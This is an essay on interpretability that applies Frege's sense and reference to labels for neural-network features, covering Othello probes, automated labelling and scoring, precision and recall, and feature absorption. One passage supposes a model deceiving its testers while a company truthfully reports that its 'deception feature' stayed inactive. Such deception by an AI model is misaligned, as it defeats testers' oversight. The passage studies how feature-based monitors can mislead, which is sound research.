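A gap in Frege's theory makes the analogy less tidy. *Sense, reference, and computation* (2020) points out that his solution depends entirely on some senses being different, yet his formal system has no criterion for when two senses are the same. In a letter to the philosopher Edmund Husserl in December 1906, Frege wrote that logical analysis was impossible without an objective way to recognise a thought again. But the criterion he considered in that letter would give "a = a" and a true "a = b" the same sense, which brings the puzzle back. Frege's theory therefore doesn't settle whether "harbour" and "port" are one label for a latent or two. For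 a feature claim, it is usually enough to ask whether someone could follow one route without following the other.

Poernomo (2026), in *A Type Theory of Sense*, proposes to settle such questions by measurement. He had a language model continue the sentence "We met them near the bank, just before sunset", and measured the distances between four of the continuations with a text-embedding model. When he connected continuations less than 0.60 apart, they formed two groups, one about a financial bank and one about a riverside. At a threshold of 0.40 all four were separate, and at 0.70 they formed a single group. Two things can therefore count as the same under a coarse measurement and as different under a finer one. Likewise, two labels for a feature may agree on one dataset and disagree on a more detailed one. The example is not quite one of Frege's, because a financial bank and a riverbank are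 different things, so the readings differ in what ordinary speakers would call their reference. Poernomo avoids this result by treating the prompt as the reference and the continuation as the sense.

### Why a vector cannot be a concept

So far the analogy has treated a concept as a thing with a name, like Venus. Frege would have objected to this, as he explained in *On Concept and Object*, another essay of 1892. *Horse Sense* (Wright, 2012) explains that Frege recognised just two fundamental kinds of thing, objects and functions. Planets and numbers are objects, and concepts are functions. The predicate "… is a harbour" has a gap that an object's name can fill, and the resulting sentence is true for some objects and false for others. The concept is the function that takes each object to true or false. A vector is a list of numbers and therefore an object, so on Frege's view it cannot be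 a concept.

This view forced Frege to say that the concept horse is not a concept, even though the city of Berlin is a city. The phrase "the concept horse" begins with a definite article, so by his grammatical test it names an object. Frege blamed the awkwardness on language, and philosophers still argue over whether he was right to. The lesson for features does not depend on who is right, because a yes-or-no classification and a list of numbers are different kinds of thing on any view.

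According to Frege, a predicate has both a sense and a reference, and a concept is the predicate's reference. He therefore warned against pairing concepts with senses and objects with references. Some philosophers now use "concept" differently, to mean a sense.

A latent does, however, give rise to a function of the right kind. Ines can choose a threshold $\tau$ and define

$$F(x) = \text{true if } z_{4127}(x) > \tau, \qquad H(x) = \text{true if passage } x \text{ is about a harbour}.$$

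$F$ and $H$ are both concepts in Frege's sense. For concepts, the relation that corresponds to identity between objects is having the same extension, which means that the same things fall under both, so $F(x)$ and $H(x)$ agree for every $x$.

By this standard Ines's claim is false. The latent was inactive on 28 of the 100 harbour passages and active on 18 others, so $F$ and $H$ disagree on 46 of the 2,000 passages. That is 97.7 per cent agreement, but a latent that was never active would have scored 95. Of the 118 passages that fall under $F$ or $H$, 72 fall under both, or 61 per cent. Coextension, unlike identity, can be approximate, and a reader cannot tell from "latent 4127 is the harbour feature" how closely $F$ and $H$ overlap.

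The claim also depends on where Ines draws the boundaries of "harbour" and of the latent. Frege required every concept to have a sharp boundary, but "harbour" has none (a canal basin or a marina might or might not count), and the latent has none until somebody chooses $\tau$.

Sameness of extension also ignores differences in sense, as in Quine's example of creatures with hearts and creatures with kidneys. Some philosophers therefore compare extensions across all possible situations, not only the actual one. This is unusually practical with a neural network, because a researcher can write a new passage and run the network on it. But even this comparison cannot distinguish "triangle with three equal sides" from "triangle with three equal angles". That difference would matter to someone who wanted to know how the network arrives at its classification, though not for a monitor that only has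 to catch certain inputs.

### The objection that names have no senses

John Stuart Mill held that a proper name has no meaning beyond the thing it names. Many philosophers returned to this view, now called the direct-reference theory, after Kripke attacked the idea that names are abbreviated descriptions. Someone other than Richard Nixon could have been the US president in 1969, but no one else could have been Nixon, so "Nixon" cannot mean "the US president in 1969". Nathan Salmon and Scott Soames, among others, conclude that "Hesperus is Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" express the same proposition. If "latent 4127" and "the harbour feature" are both names, then "latent 4127 is the harbour feature" would likewise express only that a certain latent is itself. On this view, the statement is informative because of something outside the proposition, such as the discovery that two names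 belong to one thing.

A follower of Frege can reply that senses need not be descriptions. Michael Dummett and Gareth Evans both rejected the reading of Frege on which they are. A sense may be a way of thinking about an object, which a person can acquire by seeing the object or, for a latent, by watching its activations. A name could then have a sense and still refer to the same object in every possible situation. The direct-reference theorist also has to explain why Ines knew more after her experiment, and the explanation will involve the different ways she had encountered the latent. It therefore seems to need something very like senses, whether or not they are part of the sentence's meaning.

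The dispute with direct-reference theorists makes little difference to feature claims. If Ines and a direct-reference theorist stopped using the word "meaning", they would agree about what she could predict before the annotators did their work. The objection also applies mainly to names. "Latent 4127 is active on all and only the passages about harbours" contains a general term, "harbours", and nobody thinks the sentence is trivial.

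### Labels that refer to nothing

"Odysseus was set ashore at Ithaca while sound asleep" makes sense, although "Odysseus" probably has no reference. Frege concluded that such a sentence expresses a thought but is neither true nor false. "The deception feature of this model" might also have a sense but no reference. Readers understand what the phrase describes, but the network may contain no such feature. The concept of deception would be unaffected, since people would still deceive one another.

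Bertrand Russell analysed descriptions differently. On his analysis, "the deception feature was active" means that there is exactly one deception feature and that it was active, so the sentence is false if there is no such feature. The negative sentence, "the deception feature was not active", has two readings. If there is no such feature, the sentence is false when it means that there is exactly one and it was inactive, but true when it only denies that there is exactly one and it was active. A company whose model had no deception feature could therefore report that the feature was not active during a test and be right on the second reading, even if the model had been deceiving its testers by some other means.

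Common methods make it easy to miss that a label refers to nothing. A search that ranks latents by how well they match a list of deceptive sentences always ranks one first, however poor the match, so "the latent that best matches these sentences" refers to something unless there is a tie. If a researcher shortens this to "the deception feature", the new phrase may not refer to anything. If the latents themselves are products of one training run and not parts of the network, even the longer phrase doesn't refer to part of the network.

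### Features for which people have no word

Conversely, a feature may track something real in the inputs that no human language has a word for. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. In their view, some concepts belong only to people and some only to machines, and they expect even those that look shared to differ on close inspection. They suggest that a machine-only concept lay behind the 37th move the program AlphaGo played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, a move that surprised expert Go players.

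Hewitt and his co-authors propose coining new words. In 2017 OpenAI reported a "sentiment neuron", whose activation correlated fairly well with the sentiment of sentences in a standard test set. Hewitt and his co-authors would call what it tracks "sentiment$_M$", with M for machine, to remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways that nobody has yet described. This is a useful precaution against reading too much into a familiar word. But "this neuron tracks sentiment$_M$" is true by definition, and an informative claim still has to specify where sentiment$_M$ and human sentiment agree and where they differ.

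A feature that no word names cannot match an existing human concept, but people may be able to learn the concept. Schut and colleagues (2023) extracted unfamiliar patterns of play from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters who had each held a world championship title. Once a player can recognise such a pattern in a new position without using the program, the pattern has become a human concept, and the claim that a feature matches it can be tested like any other such claim.

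Hewitt and his co-authors also tried giving a language model a new word by adding an entry to its vocabulary and training only that entry's vector. For the word "good$_M$", they used pairs of answers that the model, Gemma, had itself scored high and low. Requests for an "extremely good$_M$" answer then produced answers that Gemma scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, against 3.2 for "extremely not good$_M$", although the training had never included "not". The difference is small, partly because Gemma gives most answers a 4.

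Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained a new word for each of seven kinds of answer, such as short, flattering or wrong ones, and had Gemma describe each word in English. They then replaced each word with its description and measured the effect. Averaged over the seven, the words closed 92 per cent of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples, and the long descriptions closed 83 per cent. One description clearly failed. The word for answers that use "like" a great deal closed the whole gap, but its description closed only 32 per cent, so the description had missed most of what the word did.

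One result looks like the reverse of Frege's puzzle. When asked for synonyms of a word that stood for single-sentence answers, Gemma included "lack". When the researchers then asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's replies fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median for Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 37 to 4. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym for brevity. To an English speaker, "lack" and "brief" differ in both sense and reference, so the words share only an effect on these models in one form of request.

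The researchers chose the behaviour first and then fitted a vector to it, so these trained words are not labels for features found inside a network. The experiments show that a vector can work as a word in a prompt and that a model can often describe the vector's effect. They do not show that an existing unnamed latent could get a name in the same way.

### Black and white, mine and yours

Research on a small network shows how much can depend on the choice between two labels. In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and a move turns over the opponent's discs that it encloses. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network on 20 million games of random legal moves. It was given only the list of squares played, not the board or the rules. After training, its top prediction for the next move was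 illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time.

To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, classifiers that predict a chosen property from activations, to label each square as black, white or empty. The lowest error for linear probes was 20.4 per cent, not much better than the 26.7 per cent they reached on an untrained network. Non-linear probes reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. The researchers concluded that the network represented the board, but not in a simple linear form.

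Neel Nanda doubted this. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he describes finding a neuron that was active on odd-numbered moves when square D1 was white and E2 black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. Black plays the odd moves and White the even ones, so in both cases D1 held a disc of the player who was not about to move, and E2 a disc of the player who was. The network predicts the moves of both players, so "mine" and "yours" suit its task better than "white" and "black". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) argues for the same labels, on the grounds that the rules for legal moves refer only to one's own discs and the opponent's.

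*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) compared the two sets of labels on the network that Li and colleagues trained.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy, from worst to best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 62.2 to 75.0% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 63.4 to 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 90.9 to 99.6% |

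A little algebra explains the pattern. For an occupied square, let $b$ be $+1$ if the disc is black and $-1$ if it is white. Let $c$ be $+1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. Then $m = bc$ is $+1$ when the disc belongs to the player to move and $-1$ when it belongs to the opponent. Suppose the network stores $m$ along some direction. Since $b^2 = 1$, $m \times b = c$, which averages close to zero over all turns because the players take turns. A linear probe for colour therefore gets almost nothing from that direction. A non-linear probe can recover the colour by also reading $c$ from the activation and multiplying, since $mc = b$. Nanda suspected that the earlier non-linear probe had done something like this.

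The probes' accuracies fit this explanation. About 53 per cent of squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, and the label "empty" is the same in both sets of labels. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right $53 + 47/2 = 76.5$ per cent of the time. The best linear colour probe scored 79.6 per cent in the original study and 75.0 per cent in the later one.

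If researchers had sampled only Black's turns, "black" and "mine" would have had the same extension, and every probe would have scored the same with either label. Nanda trained a linear probe on one player's turns alone, with black and white as labels, and it was almost perfect. It also worked fairly well on the other player's turns once he reversed its output. Steering on Black's turns would not have distinguished the labels either, because changing a disc from "mine" to "yours" is then the same as changing it from black to white. The labels would still have had different senses, because they classify discs by different rules, which give different results on White's turns.

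This differs from the case of Hesperus and Phosphorus, which are the same planet. "Black" and "mine" only seem to coincide on part of the data. "Mine" works like "today": its rule of use stays fixed, but what it refers to changes with the occasion. Williams and colleagues describe a feature, as a first approximation, as a correspondence between something inside the model and an external condition that the model uses. Both labels name external conditions, and we need data from both players' turns to tell which one this direction tracks.

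Li and colleagues were right that the network represents the state of the board and that a linear probe cannot read the colours well, but they wrongly concluded from this that the network does not represent the board linearly. Nanda and colleagues confirmed the new labels by adding the "mine" or "yours" vectors to the activations to flip a disc. The network then made an average of 0.10 errors in predicting the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. The more elaborate non-linear method had averaged 0.12.

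### Swapping the objects and swapping the roles

Frege's distinction also appears in interpretability as a hypothesis about what networks contain. In a workshop talk, *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, Paperno (2026) argues that language models encode a word's form, its sense and information about its referent, and that researchers can recover all three. His main evidence is an experiment he ran with two colleagues.

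In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026) studied questions such as "Is the red circle to the left or right of the blue square?" The circle, which the question asks about, is the target, and the square is the anchor. (The study calls the anchor the "reference", which is unrelated to Frege's term.) Swapping the objects' positions in the scene reverses the correct answer to the same question. Swapping their roles in the question also reverses the answer, without changing the scene.

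The experimenters looked for a direction to go with each change, in three models that take both images and text. For positions, they took the activation $h$ at the words that name an object, subtracted the average for objects of the same colour and shape, and averaged what was left over all objects in the same position $\pi$. This gave a vector $\mathrm{ID}_\pi$ for each position. For roles, they took the same object in the same scene and subtracted its activation as anchor from its activation as target:

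$$d_{\text{role}} = \text{average of } \left( h_{\text{target}} - h_{\text{anchor}} \right).$$

They did this with questions that name the target first and with ones that name the anchor first, so that word order alone would not explain the result.

Adding $\mathrm{ID}_{\text{right}} - \mathrm{ID}_{\text{left}}$ to the words for an object on the left, and subtracting it from the words for the other object, should make the model answer as if the two had swapped places, and it often did. The figures are the percentages of answers that flipped at the layer with the strongest effect.

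| Input | LLaVA | InternVL | Pixtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 75.0 | 93.8 | 87.5 |
| The scene described in text | 53.6 | 87.0 | 82.3 |
| The same text, given to the language model underneath | 47.4 | 65.1 | 46.4 |

Random vectors of the same length, vectors from shuffled labels and vectors for the wrong axis had much weaker effects. Pushing against the role direction lowered the models' preference for the correct answer more than pushing along random vectors at right angles to it did. Pushing along a role direction estimated on artificial scenes made the models more likely to answer both a question and its role-reversed partner correctly on real photographs, in all nine combinations of model and input.

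Paperno reads the position vector as a property of the referent, because it changes when the world changes but not when the roles do. He reads the role direction as a component of the sense, because it changes when the description changes but not when the world does. He describes the result as Frege's claim that sense and reference are separable, "turned into an experiment with a result".

Part of this pattern follows from the method. The position vectors are averages over objects that share a position, so they were bound to differ by position if the activations carried any such information. Transplanting activations from the scene was also bound to have no effect when only the roles differ. In these models a token's activation does not depend on later tokens, and the scene comes before the question, so the transplanted activations are identical to the ones they replace. Song and colleagues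 note that this result was to be expected. The method did not guarantee the steering results, because the vectors could have failed to change the answers or to carry over to photographs.

The answers alone also don't reliably show which variable has changed, because a change of position and a change of role both turn "left" into "right". When Pixtral worked from text descriptions of the photographs, steering the role direction raised its consistency under role reversal by 7.8 points and its consistency under position swaps by 9.4. This isn't evidence against the variables being separate, because a model needs both to get either pair right. But a question about one object, such as whether the circle is in the left half of the picture, would be a cleaner test, because only steering positions should change the answer.

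Even a clean separation of location and role would not amount to a distinction between sense and reference. Frege introduced senses to explain differences that don't affect truth. Replacing "the morning star" with "the evening star" never makes a true statement about the planet's orbit false. Exchanging the roles in "the circle is left of the square" does make a true statement false, so it changes more than how the sentence presents the same facts. The circle also has the same description, "the red circle", in both roles. An object's position is not the object itself, which is why Paperno speaks only of a property of the referent. The experiment is good evidence that location and role, the terms Song and colleagues use for their findings, are separable variables.

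The Golden Gate Bridge feature shows how loosely the Fregean terms currently fit. Paperno uses it to illustrate that sense is recoverable, since it activates on descriptions of the bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) cites it as evidence that language models have their own kind of reference, because amplifying it steers the output towards the bridge. Both works accept the measurements. If anything, a feature that stays active across English, other languages and photographs behaves more like a marker for the bridge than one way of presenting it.

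A closer test would keep the object fixed and vary the description. In a scene whose only round shape is a red circle, "the red circle" and "the round shape" pick out the same thing. If part of the activation stayed the same under both phrases, and transplanting that part changed which object the model went on to talk about, that would be evidence that the model represents the referent separately from the description. Some earlier work that Paperno cites comes close to this test. After reading that Alice is in Paris and Bob is in Tokyo, models appear to tag each person and the matching city with a shared identifier, and swapping the identifiers makes the models place Alice in Tokyo.

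Paperno proposes having a model complete a sentence such as "The blue square is to the right of …" while a third object varies. Depending on that object, "the circle" is enough to identify the target, or the model needs "the red circle". The target and its position never change. Researchers could then see at which layer the target's position becomes readable, and at which layer the wording begins to depend on the third object. If the position came first, the model would resemble older language-generation programs, which started with an object and then chose properties to describe it. If the two emerged together, the separate stages would be people's interpretation of a single process. The experiment only works if the third object affects the model's choice of words, so Paperno would check that first.

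## Labels written after looking at what activates a feature

The Othello researchers knew the possible states of a square before they looked for them in the network. Nobody has a comparable list of concepts for a sparse autoencoder with a million latents, so researchers usually start from the latent, as Ines did with number 4127. They read the passages that activate it and write a label to fit them, which guarantees some agreement between the label and the latent. The label is informative only in what it implies about other passages.

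### From passages to a label

In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) automated what Ines did by hand. They ran a language model on 10 million tokens of text and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent, they then gave 40 excerpts of 32 tokens to a second model, Llama 3.1 70B, marking the activating tokens and listing how strongly the latent activated on each. They asked the model to describe briefly what the excerpts had in common.

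The choice of excerpts can change the label. For one latent, the excerpts with the strongest activations produced a label about buffers, things that separate or protect other things. Excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths produced a label that also mentioned zones and cushions, the words "buff" and "buffs", and the television character Buffy. This second label was much better at predicting where the latent was active. For another latent, the wider sample made the label worse. The strongest excerpts gave a clear label about food, often leftovers, while the wider sample gave a vague label about words near prepositions and articles, which predicted activity little better than guessing.

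### Scoring a label by its predictions

The first large study of this kind was Bills, Cammarata and colleagues' *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 wrote a label for each neuron of an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then read the label and a set of passages, without the activations, and predicted how active the neuron would be at each token. If $a_t$ is the true activation at token $t$ and $\hat a_t$ the predicted one, the score is their correlation:

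$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat a_t - \bar{\hat a})^2}} .$$

The bars mark averages over all the tokens. The score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Most of the labels scored poorly on this method, which is called simulation scoring. OpenAI reported scores of at least 0.8 for over 1,000 of 307,200 neurons. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, object that the score depends on a second opaque model, so a high score may partly reflect that model's own skill at spotting patterns.

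Paulo and colleagues replaced the predicted strengths with yes-or-no questions. In detection scoring, a model reads the label and some excerpts and decides which excerpts activate the latent. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model decides whether they fit the label. For each latent they used 100 active excerpts, ten from each tenth of the range of strengths, and 100 inactive ones. The median score was 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, and labels assigned at random scored 0.51.

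The two scores can differ greatly for the same label. One label, which described a latent as active on verbs that link a subject to further information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The label was enough for the scorer to recognise "is needed" as the right kind of phrase once it was marked. But such verbs occur in many sentences, and the scorer could not tell from the label which of those sentences would activate the latent.

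Later work has mostly changed how labels are written. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced free prose with a structured language, which produced labels that were as accurate as prose and more concise and consistent. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an AI agent propose several rival labels for a feature and write prompts to test them against one another. This produced better labels than a model did in one attempt. It is also closer to ordinary experimental practice, because when two labels imply different results for the same prompt, at least one of them must be wrong.

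### What held-out text removes

Scoring a label on the passages that suggested it shows only whether the label summarizes those passages well. The obvious remedy is to test it on other passages. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a good example of current practice. It used one set of articles to write labels and a separate set to test them, each about 500,000 tokens. Two models wrote labels and each tested only the other's, so a label could not succeed merely because the model that wrote it would read it in an unusual way. The tests also included harder negatives, which were excerpts where the latent was inactive but another latent with a similar dictionary vector was active.

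A test can still be circular if a researcher rewords a label to cover the test passages on which it failed, because those passages then become part of the evidence used to write the label. OpenAI raised its scores by asking GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and revise its labels based on how the neurons responded. This is a sensible way to improve a label, but the revised label then needs to be tested on new passages.

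The way a test is built can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing tests from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels. The software that built the tests marked an average of 3.6 tokens in inactive excerpts and 1.9 in active ones. Chen wrote a rule that classified each excerpt by whether its number of marks was typical of an inactive one, without using the label or the text. Averaged over active and inactive excerpts, the rule was right 96.9 per cent of the time, compared with 83.8 per cent for language models that were given the labels.

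The language models may not have been counting marks. When Chen rebuilt the tests with matching numbers of marks, the counting rule did no better than chance, while the accuracy of the one original scorer he could rerun hardly changed. He also did not show that published rankings of features were wrong. But a score of 84 per cent on the original tests is no evidence for a label, because one can score 97 per cent on them without reading it.

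Comparing each label with one from another latent gives clearer evidence. Chen cut excerpts from ordinary web text at random points, so that the position of the strongest activation gave no clue, and had a commercial model called Jev simulate the activations of 49 latents. The simulated and actual activations had an average correlation of 0.331 when Jev used the real labels and 0.013 when it used labels from other latents. The labels therefore contained information about the latents, but a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in activations.

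### Precision, recall and rare concepts

Two questions about a feature and a concept are easy to run together:

- When the feature is active, is the concept present? The proportion of active cases in which it is present is the feature's **precision**.
- When the concept is present, is the feature active? The proportion of the concept's cases on which it is active is the feature's **recall**, or sensitivity.

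Reading activating passages, however many, can answer only the first question, because the feature is active on all of them. Reading only the passages with the strongest activations does not fully answer even that question.

Suppose that a concept applies to 1 token in 10,000, and that a feature is active on 95 per cent of those tokens and on 0.1 per cent of all others. In 10 million tokens of natural text, the concept applies to 1,000, and the feature is active on 950 of them. It is also active on 0.1 per cent of the other 9,999,000, which is 9,999 tokens. Its precision is

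$$\frac{950}{950 + 9999} \approx 8.7\% .$$

Now suppose a researcher builds a balanced test set, with 1,000 tokens to which the concept applies and 1,000 to which it does not. The feature is active on 950 of the first group and about one of the second, so its precision is $950/951$, or 99.9 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but anyone who used the feature to monitor natural text would get more than ten false alarms for every true one.

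The same example shows why top activations mislead. If the 950 correct cases are the strongest, the top 40 excerpts will all show the concept. A reader who checks only those excerpts will see nothing wrong, because the other 91 per cent of the feature's activations are weaker and don't appear among them.

The test sets of Paulo and colleagues are balanced differently, with equal numbers of active and inactive excerpts. That design would reveal this feature's poor match, because only about 9 of 100 randomly chosen active tokens would fit the label. But it can miss the opposite fault. Suppose a second feature is active on only 100 of the 1,000 tokens to which the concept applies, and on nothing else. All its active tokens fit the label. So do 900 of the nearly 10 million inactive tokens, but a random sample of 100 inactive tokens has less than a 1 per cent chance of including one of them. The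 label would get an almost perfect score for a feature with a recall of 10 per cent. Harder negatives make such misses more likely to appear in the test.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses a small example to compare ways of scoring labels. A neuron is active on pictures of a dog, a cat and another dog, and inactive on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The last column gives the overlap, the number of pictures where the neuron is active and the label fits, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

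| Label | Precision | Recall | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the overlap identifies "pet" as the right label, because precision alone does not rule out "animal", which is too broad, and recall alone does not rule out "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow.

Oikarinen and colleagues used this to test the scores themselves. They took concepts known to fit certain neurons, and either deleted half of the concept's cases at random or added as many random false ones. A sound score should drop after either change. Only five of the 18 scores reliably did, including the overlap, ordinary correlation and F1, which averages precision and recall so that it is high only when both are high. Correlation became unreliable when they calculated it on a mixture of top activations and random inputs, as Bills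 and colleagues had. Adding false cases then lowered it for only 60 per cent of neurons, compared with over 99 per cent on a uniform sample.

### One neuron, three datasets

A label that fits a feature on one body of text can also fail on another. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 in the model's last layer were about the meaning of songs. Among sentences from Wikipedia, the top ones began with dates and were about historical events. In a collection of novels, the top sentences were about characters pulling documents, business cards or walkie-talkies out of bags and clothes.

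Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Annotators looked at the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons, with each set of ten drawn from one of four datasets. They agreed that 80 per cent of these sets had a pattern, compared with only 14 per cent of sets of random sentences. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average. Directions chosen at random produced patterns about as often as neurons did.

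Bolukbasi and colleagues give two main reasons. First, each dataset occupies its own region of the model's activation space, so the sentences farthest along a given direction come from a different region for each dataset. Second, sentences with similar content lie close together within a region, so the farthest few are likely to resemble one another whatever the direction. The annotators also contributed. One found patterns in 56 per cent of the sets they saw, and another in 92 per cent.

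Each of the three labels for neuron 221 may correctly describe ten sentences, but it is a mistake to drop the dataset from the claim and conclude that the neuron represents song titles. Some patterns did hold across datasets. For about 2 per cent of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more frequent, or steadily less frequent, along the neuron's axis in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance. In any single dataset the figure was between 23 and 30 per cent, so most of the relationships found in one dataset did not hold in all four.

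### Labels as claims about all and only

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, interpreted the labels from Bills and colleagues strictly. The label "days of the week", for example, means that the neuron is active on all strings that refer to days of the week, and only on those. They tested 300 of the neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, looking for strings that fit the label but did not activate the neuron, and for strings that activated the neuron but did not fit the label.

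To find cases that a neuron missed, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the label and put each one in a sentence. To find cases where the neuron was active but the label did not fit, they searched a large body of text for strings that activated it and had GPT-3.5 judge each string against the label. They checked the resulting sentences by hand and excluded ambiguous ones.

On average, the neurons were active on 64 per cent of the strings that fitted their labels, and 50 per cent of the strings that activated them fitted those labels. Huang and colleagues call the first figure precision and the second recall, the reverse of the usage above, because they treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's activity. The average F1 was 0.56. The neuron for days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The neuron for four-digit years was active on "1959" but not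 on "2003", and it was also active in a sentence about revamping a website.

These were among the best labels of the original study, yet those with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores. Huang and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose that a neuron is active only on "2000" but has the label "the years 2000 and 2001", which is half wrong. The simulation score is computed from five top-activating passages, all of which contain "2000", and five random ones. If 1 passage in 10,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.05 per cent, so the label will almost always get a perfect score.

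The original labels had an F1 of 0.56, compared with zero for labels paired with neurons at random, so they contained some real information about the neurons. The experiment refuted the strict claim, which few people would have defended for a single neuron, but it is useful because it measured how far that claim was from the truth.

Testing a label this way also requires deciding what the label means. Huang and colleagues took "years between 2000 and 2003" to include 2000 and 2003. Someone who excluded those two years would get different error rates from the same activations, but would disagree with them only about the meaning of the label.

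### Words that a latent skips

Labels for neurons are easy to fault because so many neurons are polysemantic. Sparse autoencoders do better in many ways, but their training creates gaps where a latent is inactive on inputs that fit its label. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for latents that track a word's first letter, which is easy to check. In one sparse autoencoder for the model Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 looked like a detector of words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. But it was inactive on the word "short". Latent 1085 was active instead, both on "short" and on variants such as "SHORT".

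Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption, and it follows from the sparsity penalty. Let $a$ be a direction for "starts with S" and $b$ a direction for "short", each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. On most S words the activation contains $a$, and on "short" it contains $a + b$. A dictionary with the vectors $a$ and $b$ needs two latents for "short", each at 1, with a penalty of $2\lambda$. If $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, which also has length 1, replaces $b$, a single latent at $\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs the activation exactly. The penalty is then $1.41\lambda$, provided that the S latent stays at zero. The reconstruction and penalty for other S words don't change. Training therefore favours an S latent that is inactive on "short".

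The argument holds only if one concept is nested inside the other, as "short" is inside "starts with S". The researchers confirmed this with artificial data made from four known directions. The sparse autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one direction occurred only together with another, the latent for the more general direction became inactive wherever the more specific one was present.

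Chanin and colleagues also checked that, in Gemma, the information about the first letter had moved to latent 1085. The dictionary vector for latent 1085 points only slightly in the direction that a linear probe found for S words, with a cosine of 0.12. But on "short" it was about five times as active as latent 6510 usually is, so it contributed about as much in that direction as latent 6510 usually does. Ablating latent 1085 strongly reduced the model's preference for the right first letter, and this effect vanished when they first removed the S component from its vector. So the network did represent "short" as starting with S, but the dictionary didn't capture this in latent 6510. Someone who read only that latent would have wrongly concluded that the network had missed the letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published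 ones.

First letters are a special case because people can list the right answers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, estimated recall without such a list and without a label. They gave a language model 15 excerpts that activated a latent, had it write ten new texts of the same kind, and counted how many of these activated the latent. The count was high for most latents. But of 1,347 latents whose labels had scored at least 0.9, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

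The new texts seem to have been good imitations of the real examples. Human judges who did not know where each text came from rated 79 per cent of the texts that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of the texts that had activated it. About 6 per cent of the latents tested had low recall, but the share may be higher among latents in general. Tian and colleagues left out rare latents and those that often became inactive when they shortened the text, which together made up almost four-fifths of their sample.

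Rare latents seem to be less reliable. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, paraphrased texts and checked which latents stayed active. They used sparse autoencoders that keep only the $k$ largest latents for each activation. When they raised $k$ from 32 to 128, the reconstruction became more accurate, but the rate at which rare latents stayed active after a paraphrase fell from 65 to 50 per cent. Many rare latents only just make it into the top $k$, so a small change of wording can be enough for another latent to replace them. Some latents may also track exact wording, which a paraphrase changes. Such a latent is working properly when it turns off, and any label that describes it by meaning is wrong.

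### Broader and narrower labels

When a label fails a test, the natural response is to adjust it. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a latent that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, because the latent is inactive on most occurrences of the word, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow, because it leaves out the cases with "won't". Changing the label to "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" is a real improvement. The new label fits, and it makes a definite prediction about every new sentence that contains "stop", any of which could prove it wrong.

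The label that mentioned Buffy is a harder case. It clearly predicts the latent's behaviour better than the narrower label, scoring 93 per cent to 74 on detection. But buffer zones, cushions, muscular physiques and Buffy the Vampire Slayer don't form a concept that people use, so the better label is evidence against the claim that the latent matches the concept of a buffer. Much of the list shares the letters "buff", so the latent may partly track spelling, which could be tested with new words containing those letters. Adding another item for each unexpected activation would repeat Ines's gradual widening from harbours to airports and hotel lobbies.

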